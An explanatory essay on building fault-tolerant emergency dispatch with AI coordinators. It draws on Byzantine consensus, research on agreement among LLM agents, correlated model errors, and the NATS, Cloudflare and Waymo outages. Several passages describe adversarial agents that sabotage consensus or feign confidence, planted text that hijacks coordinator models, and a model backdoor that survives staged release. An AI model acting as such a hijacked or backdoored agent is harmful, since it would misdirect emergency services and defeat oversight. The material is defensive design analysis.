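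Member A can go on issuing orders for term 5, but the other members discard them and no crew's terminal receives a second signature. A is still a member, though, and will lead again in term 9, so technicians have to revoke its keys and rebuild it. Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, extended the protocol to restore members on a schedule, even if no one has noticed a fault. An attacker then has to capture two of the four members within one recovery period.

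A careful attacker controlling A could avoid giving the others a reason to change leader by sending everyone the same proposal on time, but choosing the second-nearest ambulance. Conventional programs can catch this because each member works out the answer for itself and compares. As Liskov notes, this requires the operations to be deterministic, meaning that the same request and records always give the same result. But two healthy copies of a language model may recommend different ambulances for the same call, so B can't tell whether A's odd choice is sabotage or ordinary variation.

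### When language models discuss until they agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models that start with different answers can settle on one through discussion. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it proposed a number with a short justification, saw the other agents' proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if they all held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. They had no reason to prefer any particular number.

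Without an adversary, agreement is easy for conventional programs, which could all adopt the lowest number in one round. The language models reached valid agreement in 41.6 percent of 600 such runs. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 percent of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3 percent. If the runs were divided equally between the group sizes, groups of eight must have succeeded in about 45 percent, so most of the decline came between eight and sixteen.

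The choice of model mattered more than the size of the group. Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. The larger model succeeded in 75.4 percent of runs when its instructions did not mention possible malicious agents. When they did, it succeeded in 59.1 percent and took about twice as long. Warning agents about deception may therefore slow a group's decisions, even if it makes each agent harder to deceive.

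Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest copies of the larger model. Even one adversary sharply reduced the rate of agreement. With up to three adversaries, fewer than a third of the agents were hostile, so a suitable conventional protocol would have guaranteed agreement. The adversaries were weaker than real attackers could be, because they had to send the same message to everyone and could not block messages or forge identities.

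Most failures were stalls, in which the agents were still negotiating when the rounds ran out. The agents rarely settled on an invalid number. In an ambulance service, a stall means no ambulance goes to the tram stop, and an attacker who wants only that outcome may need to capture just one agent.

The study covers one adversary strategy and two small models from one family. The large gap between those two models suggests that today's leading models would do better, perhaps much better. But a higher success rate would still fall short of the guarantee that a conventional protocol can give as long as its assumptions hold.

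### When each agent can check the answer

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They report that groups of seven language-model agents often answered correctly even when six were malicious, far more than the classical limit of two. In a pilot experiment where every agent was connected to every other, the group correctly answered nine of ten mathematics questions and eight of ten questions about safe behaviour.

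The tasks explain part of the difference. A school mathematics problem has one right answer, and an agent that sees a correct solution can check the steps and change its mind, so one sound agent can persuade six others. In the number game, no proposal was better than another, so the agents had nothing to check.

The choice of "malicious" agents explains much of the rest. They ran GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o-mini, and answered the questions as well as they could. On the mathematics questions in the fully connected network, about 63 percent of the seven agents were right before exchanging any messages. That is 4.4 agents on average, and only one agent was honest, so on average more than half of the six "malicious" agents were right from the start. Zheng and colleagues had also picked the ten questions to separate strong models from weak ones. Their results show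 that a capable agent can correct less capable ones, but they do not contradict the classical limit, which applies to opponents that act as harmfully as they can.

Zheng and colleagues then built a voting method that gives more weight to confident agents. In one version, each agent states its confidence, and in another, a small program estimates it from the model's internal activity. The second version answered every question correctly when six of the seven agents were "malicious". Both versions depend on genuine confidence scores, but an attacker who controls an agent can report any score.

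In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested adversaries that gave a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence. They compared Zheng and colleagues' method with their own, in which each agent ignores the confidence the others claim and scores their answers itself. The agent discards up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, but only if they score below its own, then revises its answer in light of the rest. The table shows how often the majority of seven fully connected agents was right after six rounds.

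| Test | Strongest model in the group | Adversaries | Senders report confidence | Receivers score answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| Common sense | GPT-5 | 1 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 10.0% | 93.3% |

A single false claim of confidence ruined the first method, even with strong models in the group. The second method held up well, but in the last row it made the results slightly worse. The four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had solved every problem before the discussion began, so consulting the others could not improve their answers.

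The receivers' method also takes a lot of computation, with 91 model calls per question for seven agents and six rounds. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on the agents' ability to judge answers, and that an overconfident agent may discard the right one. They tested only groups of seven or nine agents, with one type of adversary. That adversary relied mainly on a false confidence score, which the receivers' method ignores by design. An attacker who knew the method would probably write persuasive answers to get high scores from the scoring model, and the experiments did not test this.

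Coordinators in a dispatch room can check the answers to some questions. Each can calculate from the map, for example, whether ambulance 12 is the nearest free vehicle. But if two patients need the last ambulance, there may be no answer to verify, and the coordinators' discussion would be more like the number game.

### Why copies of one model are not independent voters

The 3f + 1 rule gives the number of faults a group can survive, but not how likely those faults are to occur together. If four coordinators run the same language model and read the same emergency call, a planted text that hijacks one may hijack all four. The attacker's chance of success is then close to one percent again, not 0.06 percent.

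Engineers met this problem in conventional software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of the programs' outputs. The same idea could protect a Byzantine protocol against bugs. However, muratbuffalo's computer science blog post *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) points out that this works only if a bug affects no more than a third of the versions, and that programmers tend to make similar mistakes in similar places.

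*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar reflections, decides whether an object is a threat and, if so, signals the launch of an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers ran each version on a million random test cases and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

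The 27 versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of tests. But they failed together much more often than independent programs would have, and in some tests eight failed at once. The statistical analysis rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software. The students hadn't copied from each other. When asked which parts were hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers, which suggests that they made mistakes in the same places because those places were difficult.

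Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracies. The experiment used one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so its exact rates may not apply elsewhere. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low, as it is for the most critical systems. Several versions can still be better than one, but a designer can't simply multiply their failure rates.

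Language models have made N-version programming attractive again because they can write many versions of a program cheaply (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). This raises the question of whether different models make independent mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance, since each question had three wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

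Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, so a service should at least avoid running four copies of one model. But buying from different companies may help less than it seems. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 percent of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. A service that picks the four most accurate models may therefore find that they fail on the same calls.

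Kim and colleagues measured ordinary mistakes on exam questions, not vulnerability to planted text. Developers use different methods to train their models to resist such text, so an attack that works on one model may fail on another. A mixed group therefore probably gives some protection against hijacking, but these results can't be used to estimate how much. It gives no protection against a false ambulance position that all four coordinators receive.

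### Letting the models propose and software count

The experiments suggest using language models to read the messy reports and propose orders, and a conventional protocol to collect the votes, change the leader and reject messages from earlier leadership terms. Agreement would then not depend on how well the models negotiate.

To count votes, software must detect when two proposals are the same. Two models may describe the same order in different words, so the service needs a fixed form with fields for the vehicle, the address and the priority. Even then, three sound models may each propose a different ambulance, all equally sensible choices, and no proposal will have a quorum.

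Some designs avoid this by voting on a single proposal from the leader. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes two, BlockAgents and Trusted MultiLLMN. BlockAgents requires a majority, and Trusted MultiLLMN requires two thirds of the votes, weighted by each agent's reputation. Both replace a leader whose proposal fails. Jo and Park object that several bad leaders in a row cause long delays, because every new attempt has to wait for the models. If an attempt took 20 seconds, two hijacked leaders in a row would delay an ambulance by 40 seconds. They also note that a mediocre proposal can win a majority while better ones are never considered.

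Their alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. One set of agents produces answers in parallel, another scores them, and the software combines the scores using a method that limits the influence of extreme ones. When each evaluator gives a single score, this amounts to taking the median. Suppose five honest evaluators give a proposal 76, 78, 80, 80 and 82 points, and two hijacked ones give it zero. The average falls to about 57, but the median is 78. Jo and Park assume that a majority of each set is honest and that messages arrive within a known time, so their design is as vulnerable to jamming as the three-member group with signatures.

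Correlated errors also affect the scoring. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A panel of evaluators can therefore approve a bad order unanimously, and taking the median of their scores will not prevent this. A conventional program should make every check that doesn't need a language model, such as whether the vehicle is free and how far away it is.

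*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a smaller vote with 2f + 1 agents, on the grounds that a model's errors are "incorrect but not adversarial" and can be treated like crashes. The comparison is loose, since a crashed agent casts no vote and a mistaken one votes for the wrong answer. But 2f + 1 agents are enough if a trusted program counts the votes, because f + 1 right answers outvote f wrong ones whether or not the agents giving the wrong answers are hostile. The group needs more agents only when it has no such program and an agent can tell different members different things.

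A trusted counter is itself a single point of control, but it can be a short conventional program, which is far easier to inspect and protect than a language model. The ambulance terminals can also do the counting themselves, as in the removal of coordinator A, so that an attacker would have to tamper with each vehicle. The terminals still need a list of the coordinators and their keys. Someone who can edit that list can add two coordinators of his own and supply the two matching signatures that a terminal requires, so changes to the list need approval from several people.

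## When the backup fails too: UK air traffic control in 2023 and Cloudflare in 2025

Four coordinators that run the same language model may all fail on the same message, and conventional software with a backup can fail in the same way. Two of the best-documented cases are the failure of Britain's flight-planning system on 28 August 2023 and the outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites. Nobody attacked either system, and neither failed component was an AI coordinator. But the British system relied on a standby machine and Cloudflare relied on many separate sites, and an AI-coordinated command system would also use these designs.

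### A valid flight plan that stopped both machines

Airlines send flight plans to Eurocontrol, a European body that converts each plan to a standard format and adds waypoints, the named positions that mark out a route. Eurocontrol then sends flight plans to NATS, the company that controls air traffic over most of the UK. A program at NATS extracts the UK part of each route for the controllers' screens.

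At 08:32 on a bank holiday Monday, this program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel appointed by NATS's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), traces what happened next. The program found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then looked for the point where it would leave. It accepted an exit point only if the airline's original plan also listed it. The first two candidates were among Eurocontrol's additions, so the program rejected them. The third had the code DVL, for Deauville in northern France. The original plan also listed DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program matched the codes and produced a route that left UK airspace long before entering it.

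The flight plan followed the rules. Over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another waypoint, as the industry has long known. The flight had operated before without trouble because the fault required an unusual combination of conditions that depended on the day's exact track. NATS's design document covered duplicate codes, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left out the relevant step when it wrote the software.

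The impossible route caused a critical exception, a last-resort error that stops the program. The primary machine disconnected itself so that no false data could reach controllers. The backup took over as designed, received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected itself too. This took about 20 seconds. The two machines had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but that separation doesn't protect against a fault in software they share. Staff then had to type flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so in a busy period.

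NATS (2023) ruled out any cyber cause in a preliminary report a week later, once its engineers had traced the failure to the program's logic.

### What four hours of stored data were worth

The system behind the controllers' screens always holds flight data for the next four hours, so at 08:32 it had enough to last until 12:32. In practice, the reserve was useful for about half that time, because stored records go out of date as aircraft change speed, route and height and airlines delay or refile flights. NATS told the CAA panel that after about two hours there are more changes than staff can enter by hand, however much data is stored.

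According to NATS's final report, some staff thought that traffic restrictions would be necessary only towards the end of the four hours, while the air traffic managers were already planning to start earlier. The managers had to start earlier because they could limit traffic only by holding aircraft on the ground at airports in Europe and neighbouring regions. Most of that day's eastbound transatlantic flights were already in the air when the system failed.

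The first limit, from 11:00, was 360 flights an hour for the whole UK, about three quarters of expected demand. It fell to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00. Staff used the seven available terminals mainly to update the records of aircraft already flying, because a controller handling an aircraft without a record has to identify it and enter its details while keeping other aircraft apart.

This was graceful degradation, and NATS found no safety incident that resulted from the failure. But the CAA estimated that it affected over 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of them through cancellations, and some didn't complete their journeys until the following weekend. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

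NATS also calculated that a better manual backup, with about 200 extra staff on duty around the clock for the seven busiest months, could replace 80 percent of the automatic capacity for £10.75 million a year. This would break even only if it prevented the whole cost of such an outage every seven to nine years. The staff would also make more typing errors than the program. The panel agreed that the extra staff were not worth the cost.

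### Why the repair took six hours

Restarting the machines did not help, because the message switch that sends plans to the processing program still held the plan that had stopped them. The switch deletes a message only when the program confirms that it has dealt with it, and the program had stopped before confirming. Each time engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the same plan and the program stopped again. The switch had no rule for setting a message aside after repeated failures, though such rules are common in messaging software.

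Staff had followed procedure and created a "pause queue" to hold plans back, but it caught only new arrivals. The bad plan was in a different queue, for messages awaiting delivery, which the switch emptied automatically whenever it had a connection. Staff believed the switch was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and searched for a more complex fault in the program. The program's log was little help because it recorded a mass of data without identifying the message responsible.

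The engineers on site tried their first restart at 08:59 and phoned a specialist at 09:06. He was on call at home because of the holiday and had to be on site to do a full restart. He arrived at 11:47 after driving through heavy traffic, but the full restart failed as well. NATS called the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both the switch and the program, at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. By 12:58 the supplier's engineers had told the switch operator how to isolate the bad plan, although they did not yet know what was wrong with it.

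Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, after tests and a login problem. The first of the two servers to start did not hold the password database, so it could not verify the specialist's correct password. Once the program was running, it processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes.

NATS calculated that having the specialist on site would have brought the solution forward only to 11:23, too late to avoid the restrictions. Calling the supplier earlier might have helped more. The service returned 1 hour and 48 minutes after NATS called at 12:39, so if it had called at 09:06, the service could have returned at 10:54, just before the first restrictions began. This estimate is probably optimistic, because NATS's engineers had already eliminated several possible causes by 12:39, which the supplier said had saved it time.

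### Stopping, or setting the bad plan aside

NATS defends letting the program stop. Controllers rely on flight data to keep aircraft apart, so a wrong route can be more dangerous than a missing one. The program also had no way to determine whether one plan was faulty or many. Skipping a plan is risky too, because a later amendment to a plan the system never stored may corrupt the record.

The CAA panel accepted the need for safety but concluded that the system should have quarantined the plan, which means moving it out of the queue, alerting a person and carrying on with the rest. The timing supports this conclusion because staff would have had most of the morning to enter the plan by hand. Eurocontrol sends a plan about four hours before the aircraft reaches UK airspace.

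A test that NATS carried out in June 2024 further supports the panel. The original 2018 version of the software contained a separate check that NATS did not know about, which would have flagged the route as nonsensical and sent it to staff while processing continued. The supplier dropped this check in 2021, when it rewrote much of the program for a new route structure in Scottish airspace. The CAA did not audit the rewrite because it judged the change unlikely to create significant safety risks.

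Quarantine can also address NATS's concern about widespread faults if the program counts the plans it sets aside. It might continue after one suspect plan but stop after ten in five minutes, and it could hold back any amendment to a quarantined plan along with the original. An attacker would then need ten bad plans in five minutes to stop the system, instead of the one needed without quarantine, but could still keep staff busy by sending fewer.

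Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented the backup from receiving the data that had just stopped the primary. A command system built this way would record which message the coordinator was handling when it failed and give the standby all the other messages first. A person could look at the withheld message while the standby works through the queue.

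After the failure, NATS first added filters to the message switch to catch similar flight plans, then installed a permanent fix on the night of 18 September 2023. It also began to review when engineers should call suppliers and how they learn about the connections between systems. The CAA said it would work with NATS to ensure that the program keeps running after errors nobody specified in advance, which matters more than fixing this particular error. NATS plans to replace the whole system in 2030, 15 years later than it once intended.

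### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose two machines each have a 0.01 probability of failing in a given period. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Now suppose a tenth of each machine's failures are common-cause failures, which stop both machines at once. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.001. Each machine's other failures have a probability of 0.009, and the probability that they coincide is 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The probability that both machines fail is therefore about 0.0011, or about 11 times the figure for independent failures.

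Reliability engineers call the shared fraction beta. With p for the probability that one machine fails, the probability that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term usually dominates, which limits what extra machines can achieve. The table assumes that a shared cause stops every machine at once.

| Machines | Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that all fail |
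|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 0.00010 |
| Two | One tenth | 0.00108 |
| Three | One tenth | 0.00100 |
| Two | One hundredth | 0.00020 |

Adding a third identical machine reduces the risk by only about 7 percent, while cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth reduces it by about 80 percent. An owner who can afford only one improvement should therefore usually look for what the existing machines have in common.

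Beta, the share of failures that disable both the main system and its backup, is hard to estimate. At NATS, it was close to zero for power cuts, because the machines had separate supplies, and close to one for software errors. NATS and its supplier told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware faults and failed connections. As hardware becomes more reliable, software errors make up more of the remaining failures, so beta rises even if nobody changes the software.

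A long record of good service can also be misleading. NATS and its supplier pointed out that the program had handled over 15 million flight plans without encountering this combination. At about 8,000 plans a day, a fault that affects one plan in 15 million would appear roughly once every five years. The check that would have caught the plan was in the software until 2021, so the plans processed before then are weak evidence of how the rewritten program would perform.

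The formula also treats failures as chance events. An attacker who discovers a shared fault can trigger it at will, so a probability of 0.0011 no longer measures the risk. Leaving a fault that needs six rare conditions may be reasonable if they can arise only by accident, but it's less reasonable if outsiders can choose the input.

### One file across Cloudflare's network

Cloudflare's machines inspect each request to a customer's website before passing it on. One module uses a machine-learning model to score how likely the request is to come from a bot, an automated program. The model bases this score on traits called features, which are listed in a file. Cloudflare refreshes the file every few minutes and sends it to the whole network, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

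According to the account Cloudflare (2025) published the same day, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies the file at 11:05 UTC. The query that builds the file listed a table's columns without specifying the database, so after the change it also returned columns from a second database, creating duplicate entries. The module normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200 so that it could reserve memory in advance. The new file exceeded that limit, and the program crashed because it did not handle the resulting error. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although a rise from about 60 features to over 200 would more than triple the number.

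Visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites began to see error pages at about 11:20. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, because the network kept recovering and failing again and the company's status page, which runs on another firm's equipment, had also gone down. The status page outage was a coincidence. The network kept recovering and failing because the database change was going out gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it.

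Engineers identified the file as the trigger after about two hours. At 14:24, they stopped the system from producing new files, since the next one would have overwritten any correction within minutes. They then distributed an earlier file by hand and restarted the affected programs. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, but the remaining services took until 17:06 to recover. Many customers could not log in to their control panels during the outage, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that had also failed. When that service came back, the backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel.

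ThousandEyes (2025), monitoring from outside, observed that the machines were reachable but returned errors. A standby designed to take over only when the connection was lost would have stayed idle. Even if it had taken over, it would have received the same file.

### Limits, staged release and separate cells

The limit of 200 features did not cause the outage by itself. Exceeding it should have triggered a safe response, and the obvious one was to reject the new file, keep using the old one and alert an engineer. A sanity check tests whether the content makes sense, for example whether each feature appears only once and whether the number of features has tripled in five minutes. Cloudflare had trusted the file because its own systems produced it, and promised afterwards to check such files as strictly as customer input.

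Checking the file itself can't catch every error. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real visitors. Checking the scores on a sample of recent traffic before release would have exposed the zero scores.

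**Staged release** limits how many machines can receive a bad change before somebody notices. Suppose Cloudflare had sent each new file to 1 percent of its machines for five minutes, then to 10 percent for ten minutes, and then to the rest. If monitoring had detected the errors in the first stage, the file would have disrupted 1 percent of the network for five minutes instead of the whole network for about three hours. However, good files would also reach most machines 15 minutes later, giving new bots that much longer to operate.

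Cloudflare already released its software in stages but sent configuration files everywhere within seconds. On 5 December 2025, another rapid configuration change disrupted about 28 percent of the applications behind its network for 25 minutes (InfoQ, 2026). Cloudflare then decided to treat configuration like software. Each team that owns a service must define how a release proceeds, which measurements show success or failure, and what happens if it goes wrong. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May 2026 that the work was complete, though this is the company's own assessment.

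The database change shows that staging one step may not be enough. Engineers introduced it gradually, but the file built from any updated part of the database went to every machine, so the change had global effects from the start. Designers also have to stage whatever a change produces.

Returning to the last good version requires a stored copy, a record that it worked and a way to install it that doesn't depend on the failed system. A version that worked may still contain a security hole that a newer one closed, and an attacker could cause a failure hoping that operators will reinstall it. Engineers can set the machines to reject versions below a minimum number, and raise that number after each security repair.

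Fault isolation goes further by dividing a service into **cells**. Each cell is a complete copy of the service, with its own machines and data, and serves only some of the users. An ambulance service might have eight cells, one for each district, so a crash in one would leave the other seven working. Cloudflare's data centres were in many places, but they were not separate cells because the same file reached all of them at once.

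Cells also need spare capacity to cover for one another. When one of eight fails, each of the other seven takes on a seventh of its work. If all eight were running at 90 percent of capacity, the remaining seven would need about 103 percent and could fail in turn, so each cell must normally stay below 87.5 percent. The transferred work may also include the message that caused the first failure, as it did at NATS. That message could then stop one cell after another unless the failed cell holds it back.

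### Changing the model on a whole fleet

If every vehicle and control room in a service runs the same AI model, an update to the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or just to its standing instructions can affect the entire fleet at once. New instructions may be a few lines of text that an administrator can change in seconds, so a service might easily treat them as harmless settings and skip the tests it requires for new weights. Cloudflare made the same distinction between software and configuration.

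Size and format checks give little protection here. A file of weights can have the right size and structure and still make the model send ambulances to the wrong hospital, and a well-written instruction can have unintended side effects. The service has to test what the model does. It can replay last month's calls through the new version and examine every case where its order differs from the old version's. It can then run the new version on live calls without sending its orders, and after that let it direct a single district.

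The rarer the errors, the longer that trial must be. If the new version mishandles one call in a thousand and the district receives 200 calls a day, the chance of at least one error on the first day is 18 percent. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 3,000 calls, or 15 days. Somebody must also recognise the error, which is harder when a model gives a plausible wrong order than when a program crashes. A trial during a quiet fortnight will not show how the model handles a flood.

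Ordinary staged release is much better at catching mistakes and crude sabotage than at catching a deliberately corrupted model. A backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted could pass every stage and then take effect across the fleet when the attacker chooses. Staging also limits what an attacker who has stolen the right to publish updates can do, if they cannot skip the stages. An emergency route that sends changes to every vehicle at once is a single point of control and should need approval from several people.

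During a staged release, some districts run the new model while their neighbours run the old one. The two models may disagree about who should cover a call near the boundary, so the service needs a fixed rule that does not depend on either model. Vehicles should keep the previous version ready to run, because a large file of weights may take too long to send over a busy radio network during an emergency. Reverting to the old model does not recall orders the new one has already given, so dispatchers have to review those separately.

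### The case against diversity

The arithmetic is a reason to use backups that differ from the primary, and the CAA panel asked NATS to review its policy on diverse software. NATS already uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar. It had not done so for flight plans because of the cost of developing a second program, connecting it and proving it safe. Neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any other air traffic provider that used different backup software for flight plans.

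The supplier missed the step for duplicate waypoints partly because the code was more complex than it had expected. A second program, written by another team from the same document, might have had the same fault. Students in Knight and Leveson's experiment often made the same mistakes as each other. Using different programs can reduce beta, but an owner can't assume that it is zero.

Using a different program as the backup can also weaken security, because engineers have to find and repair flaws in two programs instead of one. An attacker who can force a failover may only need to exploit a flaw in the backup.

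NATS has about 270 systems and says that complex faults often lie at the interfaces between them. Its engineers knew the message switch and the processing program well as separate systems, but it took the supplier to understand how the two behaved together. NATS also said it was effectively impossible to keep a complete map of the systems up to date. A different backup program would have added another connection, and another system for the engineers on duty to learn, when each of them already covers 50 or more.

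Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software during the outage. This made the outage harder to understand, because some customers saw errors while others received wrong scores with no error. But it also let engineers reduce the damage at 13:05 by moving two important services to the older version, where the effects were milder.

NATS might have gained something similar by keeping the 2018 version of its program on the backup machine, which would have sent the Paris flight's plan to a person. This would have cost far less than writing a new program. However, the supplier had rewritten the software to handle new routes, so the old version might have failed on other flights, and someone would have had to maintain both versions.

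A separate check on the results costs less to build than a second program. The rule that an aircraft must enter UK airspace before it leaves takes a few lines of code, and another team can write and test it without knowing how the main program works. Similarly, a short conventional program can check an AI coordinator's orders and reject any sent to a vehicle that is already carrying a patient, whichever model produced them. Such checks catch only the errors their designers anticipated, so a service that cannot tolerate its main system and backup failing together may still have to pay for a backup with a different design.

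## When the centre cannot answer: stalled robotaxi fleets

NATS and Cloudflare both lost programs that their whole service depended on. A command centre can also fail while its equipment still works, because too many executors need an answer at the same time. This happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Software in each car does the driving but sometimes sends a question to remote staff, and that evening a great many cars sent the same question.

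### The evening of the power cut

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then cross in turn, and it reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, a car first sent a request for a person to confirm that it should go. A car that mistook a hidden red light for a dark one could drive into cross traffic, so waiting a few seconds for a person to check seems reasonable. Waymo says these checks had worked in smaller outages.

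Waymo (2026), a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, gives the timeline. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo started calling cars back because of power cuts at its own sites. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to staff began to rise far above their usual number, and staff took longer to answer. Because the cars wait for an answer, some of them stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to depots.

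Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help under the commission's definition. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to fetch it in the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to confuse stops with cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

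Poor connectivity, as well as the number of requests, may have contributed to the delay. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by Lightsource said that poor local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. In a later filing, Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and says that staff were too busy to record many others. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, although the city had twice messaged the companies to keep their cars out of the area. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency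 services 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

According to the SFCTA, Waymo later told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline. A single cause had therefore both left cars blocking the road and slowed the phone line for reporting them. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, perhaps because cars heading to a depot still had to cross dark junctions.

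### Why the requests piled up

Waymo does not publish how many requests its cars send. All seven companies that answered questions for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, refused to say how often people help their cars. The arithmetic therefore has to use invented figures.

Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can deal with 20 a minute. On an ordinary day 12 arrive each minute, and most cars get an answer almost at once. In a power cut, 30 arrive each minute. If a is the number arriving per minute and s the number that staff can answer, then after t minutes

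backlog = (a − s) × t

The backlog grows by ten requests a minute for as long as the power cut lasts. After an hour it reaches 600, and a new request will wait half an hour. When the power returns and arrivals fall to 12 a minute, staff cut the backlog by only eight a minute, so they need another 75 minutes to clear it.

The queue would not reach 600 in a fleet of fixed size, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If the 30 requests a minute come from 300 cars that each send one every ten minutes, the queue settles at about 100 cars, because the other 200 send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. A third of the fleet is standing still at any moment, and each request takes about five minutes. In a real city the queue could grow further, because stationary cars block others, which then need help too.

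Companies can normally manage with few staff because their cars seldom need help at the same time. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 people worldwide were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio is too low when a power cut leaves many cars needing help at once. Waymo says in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that if one of its four centres goes down, work moves automatically to another. This failover protects against the loss of a centre, but it doesn't add staff when everyone is busy.

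In the example, 15 people could keep up with 30 requests a minute, but a larger power cut would overwhelm them too. Reducing the number of requests works better. Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, so the cars have more context and need fewer confirmations. If each car in the example sent a request every 30 minutes instead of every ten, only ten requests would arrive each minute and the original staff could cope. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, which might have shortened the 55 minutes before it suspended the service.

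The blackout mark lets one decision replace hundreds, so it is also a point of control. A false mark would be dangerous if it made cars treat working lights as four-way stops. The mark should therefore reduce the need for confirmation only after a car's own cameras have found the signal dark.

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety issue for its rulemaking to address. The SFMTA disagrees and wants mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. His argument is persuasive because an earthquake could cut off power, the phone network and the roads to the depots at the same time.

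### The Wuhan stoppage and its disputed cause

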